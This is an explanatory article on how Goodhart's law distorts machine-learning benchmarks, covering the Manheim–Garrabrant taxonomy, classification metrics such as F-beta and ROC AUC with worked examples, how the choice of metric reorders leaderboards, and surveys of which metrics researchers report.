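# Goodhart's law in machine-learning benchmarks: how optimising a chosen metric distorts which classifiers get published

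## What is Goodhart's law, and how does a benchmark make a metric a target?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop working as a measure once people try to push it in a chosen direction. It comes from monetary economics but is now applied wherever people use numbers to guide decisions, including school tests, hospital waiting times and citation counts. It also applies to machine learning, where researchers compare methods on benchmarks, each consisting of a shared dataset, a task and a scoring rule. The task is very often classification, and the method being tested is then a classifier, a model that assigns each case to a class (an X-ray to "tumour" or "no tumour", for example). The scoring rule, or metric, turns the classifier's results on test data into one number, and the best published number at a given time is the state of the art. Because researchers know the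 metric before they start, they can tune for it, choose what to report based on it and drop work that scores badly. Each of these choices can make a high score a less reliable sign of a good classifier.

### Goodhart, Strathern and Campbell

Charles Goodhart was a monetary adviser at the Bank of England when the Bank changed how it controlled credit. In *Competition and Credit Control* (2014), he recalled the plan the Bank published on 14 May 1971 to replace direct controls on banks, such as lending ceilings, with interest rates and market operations. Such a policy needs reliable knowledge of how much money people want to hold, which the Bank's economists thought they had. They had fitted equations to past data, and one of the economists, Price, judged the fit good enough for the equations "to be a useful guide for monetary policy". Hacche's *The demand for money in the United Kingdom* quoted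 that verdict and then re-examined the question in light of more recent experience.

*Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) describes how central banks in several countries, including Britain, targeted quantities that had a stable relationship to inflation, and how in most cases the relationship then broke down. Goodhart drew the general lesson in 1975, writing that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". The older lending ceilings had already shown how this can happen. Firms could draw on agreed overdrafts whenever they liked, so pressure from the authorities to restrict lending gave them more reason to borrow early, before an expected squeeze.

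Most people know the law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's words: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." They come from *‘Improving ratings’*, her 1997 paper on the spread of audit in British universities. According to FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, Strathern had examination results in mind. If everyone expects an upper-second degree, the degree no longer distinguishes between students. Her version is catchier than Goodhart's and also stronger, because he wrote of a tendency, which leaves room for a measure to get somewhat worse and still be useful.

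The psychologist Donald Campbell proposed a related, arguably earlier, law. He wrote that the more heavily people use a social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and that the indicator will then distort the process it is meant to monitor. One of his examples resembles a benchmark. In Texarkana, in the United States, private contractors taught struggling pupils and were paid according to the pupils' gains on a test. The contractors taught the answers to items on the final test, and argued in their defence that everyone had agreed to define the goal as a higher score on that test.

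### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

These statements don't specify what goes wrong. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four things that can. In its set-up, a "regulator" wants a goal G but can observe only a proxy M, and so admits whatever has M at or above a cut-off c. On a benchmark, G is how well a classifier does the job that people want done, M is its score, and c is often the state of the art. A Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation makes the statistical relationship between G and M collapse.

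Regressional Goodhart is the mildest of the four kinds, and it is unavoidable. The metric M is the goal G plus noise, so selecting for high scores selects both good classifiers and lucky ones. On a test set of 1,000 cases, with classifiers whose true accuracy is near 80%, the random choice of test cases moves a score by about 1.3 percentage points (one standard deviation, √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000)). If the classifiers' true accuracies are normally distributed around 80% with a standard deviation of 1 point, real differences account for 1 / (1 + 1.6), or 38%, of the variance in scores. A classifier that scores 83% then has an expected true accuracy of only about 81.2%, though this is still higher than the expected accuracy of one that scores 82%. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of goal-directed systems, describes this kind as the easiest to overcome, by using Bayes' rule, as in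 the calculation above.

In extremal Goodhart, the link between score and quality holds over the usual range but fails at the extreme. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what the instrument can withstand. Errors in the test labels can cause the same problem for a classifier. Suppose annotators mislabelled 3% of the cases in a two-class test set. A classifier that got every case right would score 97%, and up to that point a higher score generally means a better classifier. To score 99%, a classifier has to agree with at least two thirds of the annotators' mistakes, so its true accuracy is at most 98%. At a score of 100%, its true accuracy is exactly 97%. Scores in the ordinary range show no sign of this change, which is why *Embedded Agency* treats extremal Goodhart as harder to anticipate than the regressional kind. Manheim and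 Garrabrant also describe a variant in which the true relationship never changes but people have learned too simple a version of it from ordinary cases.

Causal Goodhart requires someone to act on the system, not merely select from it. For example, a teacher who alters grades raises the scores without anyone learning more. Similarly, suppose a researcher removes 100 cases from a 1,000-case test set because the annotators disagreed on them. If a classifier got 800 of the original cases right, including 50 of those removed, its score rises from 80% to 83.3% (750 out of 900), although the classifier has not changed. In a subtler version, the action does help. If every team starts from the same strong pretrained model, all the scores rise and the classifiers probably improve too, but the remaining differences between entries are mostly error, so the ranking becomes less informative.

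Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with their own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant write the effect of an incentive as a sum, in which the agent's new goal is the old goal plus the regulator's metric. For a benchmark, the organisers and reviewers act as the regulator, and the agents are researchers who want to publish. The effect can occur even when the researchers are honest, as long as a paper with a high score is worth more to its authors than an equally good classifier with a middling one. In extreme cases, a team can submit many variants to a leaderboard and use the returned scores to infer the hidden test labels.

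Goodhart has also studied this last kind in machine learning. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, modelled people who face a published prediction rule, such as a credit score, and can misstate their characteristics at a cost. If misstating a characteristic by an amount a costs (c/2)·a², and the rule gives that characteristic the weight β, the best misstatement is a = β/c, which raises the prediction by β²/c. With β = 2 and c = 4, each person misstates the characteristic by 0.5 and gains 1 point. A statistician who anticipates this can subtract 1 point from everyone's prediction. Nobody then gains from misstating, but everybody keeps doing it, because anyone who stopped would look worse than they are. The same problem seems to arise on benchmarks, although there the people who build the model would do the gaming, rather than the people it scores. Once readers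 discount every reported score a little, an author who reports an uninflated score makes their model look worse than it is.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to an earlier version of this grouping, includes the objections that "adversarial" is too broad to be of much use and that "regressional" does not feel like anything the original law was about. The second objection is right historically. Goodhart was writing about a regularity that broke down when people tried to use it for control, not about lucky draws, and Manheim and Garrabrant concede that their categories do not match the original discussions. The wide definition is still useful for benchmarks, because luck and gaming can both produce a top score that overstates how good the classifier is. They need different remedies, however, since a fresh test set will expose luck but will not fix a metric that measures the wrong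 thing.

### When more optimisation does harm

Chasing a metric can stop helping after a while or it can make things worse, and the difference matters a lot in practice. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, worked out when each happens. They use the same sum as before, M = G + ξ, where ξ is the discrepancy between measure and goal, and look at the correlation between M and G among the top fraction α of scores as α shrinks. They call Goodhart's law weak if this correlation fades to zero, which makes further optimisation useless, and strong if it turns negative, which makes further optimisation harmful.

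Which of the two applies depends on the tails of ξ, or how often very large discrepancies occur. When goal and discrepancy both follow normal distributions, the correlation goes to zero, but extremely slowly. When the goal has an upper limit and the discrepancy follows an exponential distribution, quality improves with the score for a while and then levels off. When the discrepancy follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the correlation among the top scores becomes negative. The very highest scores then come mostly from extreme discrepancies, and the true quality behind them falls back towards the average.

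When the discrepancy between metric and goal is heavy-tailed, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb is to select no smaller a fraction of candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the overall correlation between metric and goal. The limit is the top 49% for ρ = 0.9 and the top 14% for ρ = 0.99, and picking the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. Selection can be far stricter when the discrepancy is normally distributed. By their approximate formula, a metric with ρ = 0.99 then stays useful until one is selecting roughly one candidate in 50 billion.

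In a benchmark, the luck in drawing a test set is close to normally distributed, which puts it on the harmless side. Leaked test answers, or a fault in the scoring script that one method happens to benefit from, would leave most entries unaffected and distort a few a great deal. This is an inference from the theory, not a measurement, but it suggests that rare, large exploits are a bigger worry than noise among the top scores. The results above also assume that ξ is independent of G. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that without this assumption the harm can grow without limit. Of the later work, *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) offers a formalisation that does not need independence, and Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi examine the role of causality in *On the strength of goodhart's law*.

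### How a classifier gets its score

Most classifiers compute a score for each case, then predict the positive class if the score is above a threshold and the negative class if it is below. Comparing these predictions with the true labels gives four counts, which make up the confusion matrix. Here is one for an invented test set of 1,000 cases, 100 of them truly positive.

| | Predicted positive | Predicted negative |
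|---|---|---|
| Truly positive | 60 true positives (TP) | 40 false negatives (FN) |
| Truly negative | 30 false positives (FP) | 870 true negatives (TN) |

The share of cases that are truly positive is the prevalence, here 10%. Several common metrics follow from the same four counts.

| Metric | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all cases | 0.930 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.667 |
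| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.600 |
| F1 | 2·TP / (2·TP + FN + FP) | 0.632 |
| F2 | 5·TP / (5·TP + 4·FN + FP) | 0.612 |
| F0.5 | 1.25·TP / (1.25·TP + 0.25·FN + FP) | 0.652 |

Accuracy is the share of correct decisions. It sounds like the obvious thing to want, but a "classifier" that calls every case negative would reach 0.90 on this test set without finding a single positive. Precision is the share of predicted positives that are correct, and recall is the share of true positives that the classifier finds. A classifier can usually buy one at the expense of the other, so researchers often combine them in the F-beta score, a weighted harmonic mean:

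F-beta = (1 + β²) · precision · recall / (β² · precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the smaller of the two. Perfect precision with a recall of 0.1 gives an F1 of 0.18, where an ordinary average would give 0.55. The number β is a metric setting, a choice within the metric that changes which classifiers score well. F1 weights precision and recall equally, F2 gives more weight to recall, and F0.5 gives more weight to precision.

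All of these values depend on the threshold. Suppose a lower threshold lets the same classifier find 80 of the 100 positives but also produces 120 false alarms. Recall rises to 0.80 and precision drops to 0.40. F1 falls from 0.632 to 0.533 and accuracy from 0.93 to 0.86, but F2 rises from 0.612 to 0.667. Whether the change was an improvement depends on how harmful a missed positive is compared with a false alarm, which cannot be determined from the data.

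Prevalence also affects these metrics. If only 10 of the 1,000 cases are positive, and the classifier keeps its original threshold and its error rates within each class, it finds 6 of the 10 and raises 33 false alarms. Precision falls from 0.67 to 0.15, while accuracy rises slightly to 0.96.

Two further metrics avoid the choice of a threshold by looking at the whole ordering of the cases. ROC AUC is the probability that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one, with ties counting half:

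ROC AUC = (pairs in which the positive scores higher + ½ · tied pairs) / (number of positives × number of negatives)

It also equals the area under the ROC curve, which plots recall against the share of negatives that the classifier wrongly flags, as the threshold moves. Take six cases in descending order of score, with the labels negative, positive, positive, negative, negative, negative. Of the eight possible pairs of a positive and a negative, the positive has the higher score in six, so the ROC AUC is 0.75. PR AUC is the area under the curve of precision against recall. A common way to compute it, average precision, adds up the precision at each threshold multiplied by the gain in recall there:

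PR AUC ≈ Σ (recall at step k − recall at step k−1) · precision at step k

In the example, the positives are at ranks two and three, where precision is 1/2 and 2/3. Each positive adds half of the recall, so the sum of the precisions, each weighted by 1/2, is 0.58. Random scores have an expected ROC AUC of 0.5 at any prevalence, but their PR AUC is close to the prevalence, so the same PR AUC can be excellent on one dataset and poor on another.

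### From experiment to leaderboard

A metric is in some sense a target from the beginning. Thomas and Uminsky quote a standard textbook definition on which a program learns if its performance, "as measured by P", improves with experience, and they conclude that deep learning by definition makes a measure the target. That is true of the training algorithm, but the quantity it minimises is often not the benchmark's metric, which has much of its effect through people's decisions.

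Suppose a group has built the classifier from the tables above for a benchmark that ranks by F1, where the state of the art is 0.640. The group first tries different learning rates, model sizes and thresholds on validation data, which is separate from the training data, and keeps the settings with the highest F1. It discards the lower threshold, which found 80 of the 100 positives, because its F1 is lower. Nobody outside the group will hear of that threshold, though a hospital might have preferred it.

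Training usually starts from random numbers, so the same code might give an F1 of 0.62 on one run and 0.645 on the next. The group has to decide whether to report an average, a typical run or the best one. Reporting the best run without telling readers about the others is called best-of-N reporting. The group also has to choose which metrics and datasets to include in the results table. It may include a precision of 0.667 because it compares well with a rival's, and leave out a recall of 0.600 because it doesn't. This is selective reporting, even if every number in the table is correct.

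Next the group decides whether to submit. With an average of 0.632 against a state of the art of 0.640, it may conclude that the result isn't worth a paper and move on. If it does submit, reviewers have to judge an unfamiliar method in limited time, and the easiest way is to compare its score with the best published one. Authors and reviewers thus both take part in publication selection, deciding which results enter the literature. In this example, Manheim and Garrabrant's cut-off c is 0.640.

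A leaderboard ranks published results, and the ranking needs a single number. For example, the HotpotQA benchmark tests whether systems can answer questions from Wikipedia text and pick out the sentences that support the answer. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) describes how its leaderboard displays twelve scores: exact match, precision, recall and F1, each for the answer, for the supporting sentences and for both jointly. The leaderboard ranks systems by joint F1 and uses other scores, such as joint exact match, only to break ties, so eleven of the twelve scores have almost no influence on which system comes first. Schuff and colleagues also had people rate the output of ten real systems from the leaderboard. The automatic scores correlated poorly with the human ratings of the explanations, and became less expressive the more often researchers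 had used them. Ten systems is a small sample, and Schuff and colleagues call their evidence initial, but the decline with use is what one would expect from Goodhart's law.

The ranking then influences new experiments. The next group will probably start from the winning entry and inherit its architecture, its training recipe and perhaps its threshold, all of which earlier researchers chose with F1 in mind. The metric can therefore shape the work of people who have never thought about it. Most decisions in this process leave no public record, so readers have to infer the discarded thresholds, unreported runs and unwritten papers from the published papers and leaderboards.

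## Does the choice of metric change which classifier wins?

A metric can distort the choice of classifier only if another reasonable metric would lead to a different choice, which can easily happen. Suppose three classifiers are tested on the same 1,000 cases, 100 of them positive. Classifier A finds 60 of the positives with 20 false alarms, B finds 80 with 70 false alarms, and C finds 95 with 150 false alarms.

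| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.750 | 0.533 | 0.388 |
| Recall | 0.600 | 0.800 | 0.950 |
| Accuracy | 0.940 | 0.910 | 0.845 |
| F1 | 0.667 | 0.640 | 0.551 |
| F2 | 0.625 | 0.727 | 0.736 |

A has the best accuracy, precision and F1, and C has the best recall and F2. B comes first on nothing in the table, but it does win for some settings of F-beta between F1 and F2. On a fixed test set with n positive cases, F-beta puts classifiers in the same order as a simpler ratio:

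TP / (FP + β² · n)

A and B tie when 60 / (20 + 100β²) = 80 / (70 + 100β²), which gives β² = 1.3, or a β of about 1.14. B and C tie at a β of about 1.89. So A leads when β is below 1.14, B leads between 1.14 and 1.89, and C leads above 1.89.

Someone who uses one of these classifiers probably cares more about the harm its errors do than about β. If a missed positive is k times as bad as a false alarm, the total harm is 40k + 20 for A, 20k + 70 for B and 5k + 150 for C. A does the least harm for k below 2.5, B for k between 2.5 and about 5.3, and C for higher k. In screening for a treatable cancer k might be far above 5.3, while in a spam filter, where a false alarm hides a real message, it might be below 1.

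F2 ranks C first, but at k = 4 B has the lowest cost, at 150, compared with 170 for C and 180 for A. The rankings differ even though F2's formula multiplies false negatives by four, because F-beta has no fixed exchange rate between the two kinds of error. By the ratio above, one more true positive makes up for (FP + β²n) / TP more false alarms, which under F2 is 7.0 for A and 5.8 for C.

Christen, Hand and Kirielle (2023), in *A Review of the F-Measure*, describe the same problem in terms of weights. F1 is a weighted arithmetic mean of precision and recall in which the weight on recall is precision / (precision + recall), so the weight depends on the classifier's own results. In the example, recall gets 56% of the weight in A's score and only 29% in C's, though C's strength is recall. Christen and colleagues also show that very different classifiers can have the same score. One with a precision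 of 0.94 and a recall of 0.65 and another with 0.65 and 0.93 both have an F1 of 0.769.

A, B and C could be a single model at three thresholds. The choice of metric would then affect which threshold is best, but not which model. However, readers can't change the threshold if a paper reports results at only one.

### From the precision ranking to the recall ranking

F-beta equals precision at β = 0 and approaches recall as β grows. Piérard, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *What Is the Optimal Ranking Score Between Precision and Recall?*, worked out what happens to a ranking in between. If one classifier beats another on both precision and recall, it beats it at every β. If precision and recall disagree about a pair, the pair changes places exactly once, at

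β² = −(1/precision₁ − 1/precision₂) / (1/recall₁ − 1/recall₂)

For A, B and C this gives β = 1.14 for A and B, 1.42 for A and C, and 1.89 for B and C. As β rises past each value, that pair swaps places, so the ranking goes from ABC to BAC, then to BCA, and finally to CBA.

Kendall's distance, the usual measure of how far apart two rankings are, is the share of pairs that they put in opposite orders. It is proportional to the smallest number of neighbour swaps that turns one ranking into the other. Since no pair ever swaps back as β increases, the F-beta rankings form a shortest path from the precision ranking to the recall ranking, and this path has a meaningful halfway point. Piérard and colleagues find it by taking the median of the β² values at which swaps happen. In the example the median is 2.03, so β is 1.42. A and C tie there, and B is first in the rankings on either side of the tie.

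They also checked that every F-beta ranking meets some basic conditions. One is that a program that picks one of two classifiers at random for each case should never rank above both or below both. F-beta meets this condition at every β, but the plain average of precision and recall does not, since it is 0.675 for A and 0.669 for C but only 0.626 for an even mix of the two.

Piérard and colleagues call the halfway ranking the optimal trade-off, meaning that it lies at an equal Kendall distance from the precision and recall rankings and minimises the sum of the two squared distances. This definition doesn't account for how harmful each type of error is. In the example, the halfway ranking puts B first, but for a hospital where a miss is as harmful as 50 false alarms, B's errors do more than twice as much harm as C's.

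The halfway β also depends on which classifiers are entered. Suppose a cautious classifier D joins the test and finds 40 positives with one false alarm. There are now six swap values instead of three, and the halfway β falls from 1.42 to about 1.09. At that setting the order is A, B, C, D, so adding D moves first place from B to A even though D comes last. Organisers who wanted to use the halfway β would therefore have to fix it before the entries came in. Otherwise, a team could change the ranking of its rivals by submitting a classifier it didn't expect to win.

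### Why F1 follows precision when positives are rare

In the ratio TP / (FP + β²n), the number of positives n appears only in the last term. When positives are rare and false alarms are not, that term is negligible and the ratio is close to TP / FP, which ranks classifiers in the same order as precision. When positives are common, the last term dominates and the ranking approaches that of recall. Here is what happens to A, B and C if their error rates within each class stay fixed and only the prevalence changes.

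| Prevalence | A leads for β below | C leads for β above |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.78 | 6.26 |
| 10% | 1.14 | 1.89 |
| 50% | 0.38 | 0.63 |

At a prevalence of 1%, F1 and F2 both rank the three classifiers in the same order as precision, with A first. At 50%, both rank them in the same order as recall, with C first. The same metric can therefore rank the same classifiers differently on two benchmarks that differ in prevalence.

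Rare positives should favour the cautious classifier to some extent, even when the relative harm of a miss and a false alarm is fixed, because there are fewer positives to find and just as many chances of a false alarm. At 1%, a miss has to be 27.5 times as bad as a false alarm, rather than 2.5 times, before B becomes the better choice. But people often search for rare cases because missing one is serious, and recall has almost no effect on how F1 ranks classifiers when positives are rare. Piérard and colleagues calculated that if classifiers were spread evenly over all possible combinations of recall and false alarm rate, F1's ranking would be halfway between those of precision and recall only when about 38% of cases were positive.

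### Sixteen methods, forty-four rankings

Piérard and colleagues applied this theory to the leaderboard of CADA-RRE, a medical imaging challenge to distinguish ruptured from unruptured brain aneurysms (bulges in an artery) using X-ray images of the blood vessels. The leaderboard listed five scores for each entry, enough to recover the confusion matrices. In the test set, 11 in every 30 cases were positive. Because the test set was small, the 29 entries had only 16 distinct pairs of precision and recall, which Piérard and colleagues treated as 16 methods to rank.

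As β increases from zero, the 16 methods pass through 44 different rankings. The halfway point is at β = 0.426, well below the β = 1 used in F1. From β = 1.508 onwards, the ranking is the same as ranking by recall alone.

The organisers chose F2 on the sensible grounds that finding aneurysms at risk matters more than avoiding false alarms. This produced a ranking by recall alone, even though the F2 formula gives recall only four times the weight of precision. Moving the ranking four fifths of the way from precision to recall would have required a β of 0.914, so even F1, where β is 1, would have leaned further towards recall.

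This setting rewards recall so strongly that a program that called every aneurysm ruptured would have an F2 of 55/74, or 0.743, on a test set with this prevalence. The winner of the official ranking, which covered only three teams, had an F2 of 0.702.

The forty-four rankings need not have forty-four different winners, because many of the swaps may be in the middle of the table. The test set is also so small that one case more or less could change the order. Still, the choice of β clearly mattered here. The halfway β also varied widely on the leaderboards the same group examined for background subtraction, the task of separating moving objects from the background in videos.

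Broader comparisons suggest that changing the metric affects which model comes top more than it affects the overall ranking. *TabBioMed* (2026), a benchmark of biomedical data in tables, ranks models by ROC AUC on 48 two-class datasets. Replacing ROC AUC with another metric, such as PR AUC or one of several measures of how accurate the predicted probabilities are, changed the top model on between 19 and 44 of the datasets, though the overall rankings could still agree strongly. *Did We Actually Fix It?* (2026) found a similar pattern among six anomaly detectors: their order was largely stable, but the best one usually changed. This matters for benchmarks because papers advertise which model came top. Such changes would be expected if the leading models have similar scores, so they need not reflect a large difference in quality. In *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026), four metrics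 ranked five classifiers in four different orders, but two of the classifiers scored 0.7339 and 0.7343 on one metric.

Rankings can also depend on choices that hardly look like choices of metric, such as how scores are aggregated. Maier-Hein, Eisenmann and colleagues (2018), in *Why rankings of biomedical image analysis competitions should be interpreted with care*, re-analysed the 2015 segmentation challenges, in which programs outline structures in medical images. An organiser can average each team's scores and then rank the teams, or rank the teams on each image and then average the ranks. In some challenges, changing the aggregation method changed almost every team's rank. *Segmentation metric misinterpretations in bioimage analysis* reports that rankings in three later competitions also depended on the aggregation method, as well as on how closely a predicted outline had to overlap the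 true one to count as correct.

### A map of metrics

F-beta covers only part of the possible choices, since it ignores true negatives. Piérard, Halin and colleagues (2024), in *The Tile*, arranged a much larger family of metrics on a square. The horizontal position a, between 0 and 1, is the importance of true positives compared with true negatives. The vertical position b is the importance of false negatives compared with false positives. Each point on the square is then a metric:

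score = ((1−a)·TN + a·TP) / ((1−a)·TN + (1−b)·FP + b·FN + a·TP)

The metric at the centre, where all four outcomes matter equally, is accuracy. True negatives have no importance on the right-hand edge, which has precision at the bottom, recall at the top and F-beta in between, with F1 halfway up. The bottom left corner is specificity, the share of actual negatives that the classifier gets right, and the top left corner is the share of negative predictions that are correct.

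For any set of classifiers, one can colour each point by the classifier that wins there. On the right-hand (F-beta) edge, A wins from the bottom up to b = 0.57, B wins from there to 0.78, and C wins above that, so F2, at 0.80, is just inside C's stretch. Rankings by cost lie on the diagonal from specificity to recall, at a = b = k / (1 + k). The diagonal meets the F-beta edge only at the recall corner, so nobody can give a general rule for converting a cost ratio into a β.

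The map also shows where a classifier does worse than always giving the same answer. In a toy example, Piérard and colleagues compared two ordinary classifiers with one that always answers "negative" and one that always answers "positive". By accuracy, "always negative" wins when 20% of cases are positive, one of the ordinary classifiers wins at 50%, and "always positive" wins at 80%.

Halin, Piérard and colleagues (2024), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Understanding Performances of Two-Class Classifiers*, used the Tile to compare 74 published segmentation models, which assign a class to every pixel of an image. They grouped the classes into foreground, such as people and cars, and background, such as roads and buildings, and tested all the models on the same driving images. Only four models ranked first anywhere on the Tile. One of them, SETR, never ranked below 14th, while two of the others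 did badly across the upper part, where missed foreground counts most.

This is good evidence that the metric matters less than the A, B and C example might suggest. Seventy models would not have won under any metric in an infinite family, so a benchmark using almost any of those metrics would have ruled out mostly the same models. But the choice between the last four depended entirely on what the user needed.

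The Tile requires a single confusion matrix for each classifier, so ROC AUC cannot be placed on it. It can be drawn only for two classes; with ten, the same construction would need 98 dimensions. *The Optimal Ranking Tradeoffs Between Two Ranking Scores in Two-Class Classification* (Piérard, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck, 2026) has since extended the halfway method to any two metrics on the Tile, provided that all the classifiers are evaluated at the same prevalence.

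### When each model wins on its own objective

So far only the metric has changed, while the classifiers have stayed fixed. But classifiers are also trained towards a target, which can bias a comparison before anyone chooses what to publish. Tafvizi, Avci and Sundararajan (2022), in *Attributing AUC-ROC to Analyze Binary Classifier Performance*, trained two models on about 33,000 US census records to predict whether an adult earns more than $50,000. One was a logistic regression, which computes a probability from a weighted sum of the inputs. The other was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

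Training a logistic regression minimises cross-entropy. If the model gives the true class a probability p, that case adds −log p to the total, which is very large when the model is confidently wrong. Training a random forest reduces a different quantity, Gini impurity, which Tafvizi and colleagues measured on test cases as 1 − p. They compared the two models on cross-entropy, Gini impurity and ROC AUC, using data that neither model had trained on.

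| | Logistic regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| Gini impurity (lower is better) | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| ROC AUC (higher is better) | 0.88 | 0.89 |

Each model did clearly better on its own objective, but the two had almost the same ROC AUC. An invented example with ten cases shows how the ranking can reverse. A bold model gives the true class a probability of 0.95 in nine cases and 0.01 in the tenth, while a cautious model gives it 0.75 every time. The bold model has the better Gini impurity (0.14 against 0.25), but its one confident mistake gives it the worse cross-entropy (0.51 against 0.29).

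Tafvizi and colleagues present their result as a case of Goodhart's law, since each measure was a target for one model and not for the other. They prefer ROC AUC because training almost never targets it. Both claims call for caution. They say they do not defend using Gini impurity for logistic regression, so the cross-entropy comparison is the stronger of the two. Even that result did not hold among people aged 25 or under, for whom the random forest had the lower cross-entropy. Nor did either measure stop working in the way that Goodhart's original regularities did. The result shows more narrowly that a metric is a poor way to compare two models when only one was trained to optimise it.

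The argument for ROC AUC applies only to training algorithms. The people who run them will still tune for whatever metric a benchmark ranks by. Some training methods also optimise ROC AUC directly, including some that Tafvizi and colleagues cite.

### Should the metric fit the purpose?

The statistician David Hand has long argued that a metric should match what the classifier is for. In *Selecting a Classification Performance Measure*, Hand, Christen and Ziyad (2024) applied four methods (a decision tree, a logistic regression, a random forest and a support vector machine) to two public datasets and ranked the methods by ten metrics. The order changed radically from one metric to another. In their view this is no reason to look for the best metric, because the metrics measure different things and none is right or wrong in itself.

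Hand and colleagues suggest starting from the task and asking whether one kind of error is worse than the other, whether correct negatives matter, and whether the two classes should count equally. The F-measure, for example, ignores correct negatives. It comes from document search, where a collection may contain any number of irrelevant documents and nobody should get credit for leaving them out. In medicine, however, correctly identifying a healthy patient does matter. Hand and colleagues also give little weight to studies showing that two metrics usually agree. If a metric does not capture what the user cares about, its agreement with another metric on a selection of datasets is no reason to use it.

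*Does the evaluation stand up to evaluation?* (Dyrland, Lundervold and Porta Mana, 2022) argues that a metric has to reflect the gains and losses from a classifier's decisions. Its example is an imaginary factory that must sort components into durable and less durable ones, half of each. One classifier has an accuracy of 0.62 and an F1 of 0.59. Its rival has 0.75 and 0.77, and also wins on precision, recall and most other common metrics. But mistaking a less durable component for a durable one costs 335 units of money, while the opposite mistake costs 35. With these losses and the gains from correct decisions included, the classifier with the worse scores earns 3.5 units per component and its rival loses 3.5.

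Dyrland and colleagues conclude that a valid metric must be a weighted sum of the four cells of the confusion matrix, where the weights are the gains and losses of the task. Accuracy and recall have this form, so they rank classifiers correctly for at least some tasks. F1, precision and ROC AUC do not, so for any task they will put some pairs of classifiers in the wrong order. People rarely know their gains and losses exactly, but Dyrland and colleagues report that even weights that are wrong by up to 20% of the largest one rank more pairs correctly than the popular metrics do. More seriously, Hand and colleagues point out that this approach assumes that gains and losses capture what matters in the problem. They probably do for a factory, but a research benchmark has no single owner whose gains and losses one could write down.

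Benchmark organisers can defend a shared metric because it makes results comparable, even though they often don't know what applications the readers of a ranking have in mind (Piérard and colleagues, 2026). *AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry* (2025) points out that a metric only supports a ranking if everyone measures it under similar conditions. If every paper chose the metric that suited its own purpose, readers could not tell whether a new method was better than last year's.

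Authors would also be free to choose the purpose after seeing the results. Hand and colleagues themselves quote a warning that, with so many metrics, a researcher could "engineer 'better performance'" by choosing among them. Authors lose that freedom when the organisers fix the metric in advance, even if that metric fits nobody's needs perfectly.

This is a strong argument for agreeing on a metric, but not for any particular metric, so it doesn't justify choosing F1 out of habit. Comparing classifiers requires the same test set and the same four counts for each one, but not a shared ranking. With the counts for A, B and C, a hospital that considers one miss as bad as ten false alarms can calculate weighted error totals of 420 for A, 270 for B and 200 for C, even if the leaderboard ranks by F1 and puts A first.

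## How does a research field settle on one metric?

The hospital in that example could work out its own ranking because it had all four counts, but most benchmarks give readers much less. *A critical analysis of metrics used for measuring progress in artificial intelligence* (Blagec, Dorffner and colleagues, 2020) analysed 32,209 results from 3,867 papers, using data from Papers with Code, a website that collected benchmark scores. For 77.2% of the 2,298 benchmark datasets, the site listed only one kind of metric. It listed accuracy for 38% of the datasets, precision for 16% and some form of F-measure for 13%.

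The F-measure was nearly always F1, and F-beta with any other β appeared only once. So almost nobody had chosen β, although varying it produced 44 different rankings of the aneurysm classifiers. The Matthews correlation coefficient, which uses all four cells of the confusion matrix and which some researchers prefer when one class is rare, did not appear.

These figures describe leaderboards as of mid-2020 and depend on what the site's annotators chose to record. Blagec and colleagues warn that the papers themselves may contain more results.

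### What newer surveys found

For *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) used a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences: ICML (general machine learning), FAccT (fairness and accountability) and CHIL (health). Accuracy was the most common metric for two-class classifiers at ICML and FAccT, at over 50%, with ROC AUC second. At CHIL, ROC AUC came first. The Brier score and log loss, which evaluate predicted probabilities, were below 15% and 5% respectively. The survey's error bars account for sampling error but not for any papers the language model misread.

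Flores and colleagues object that these habits don't fit the decisions people make. Accuracy is measured at one fixed threshold and weights both kinds of error equally. ROC AUC and PR AUC suit a quota, such as when a limited number of intensive-care beds go to the patients with the highest scores. They think that a doctor usually decides about each patient separately, without anyone knowing the right threshold in advance. The survey can't confirm this judgement about applications, because it counted only metrics.

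Piérard and colleagues estimate in a footnote that roughly 10% of the papers at CVPR 2025, a leading computer vision conference, use F1 or mention it, even if only in passing.

Some fields haven't settled on one metric. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues, 2026) sampled 101 papers at random from those published between 2019 and 2023 on predicting which parts of a program contain bugs. Each paper used between one and nine metrics. Because the sample ends in 2023, the audit does little to update the counts for 2024. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) may lead to a broader update, as it sets out a fixed protocol for a future audit of the metrics, averaging rules and thresholds that articles report.

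### The reasons organisers give

To see whether competition organisers justify their choice of metric, Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, read 42 papers describing tasks at SemEval, an annual series of language-processing competitions. In 31 of them, the organisers gave no argument for their metric or only a stock phrase such as "As is standard". Another six gave a weak argument, for instance that the classes were imbalanced. Opitz considered the arguments in the other five sensible. Other readers might judge some of the arguments differently, but it is easier to agree on whether a paper gives a formula for its metric, and only ten did.

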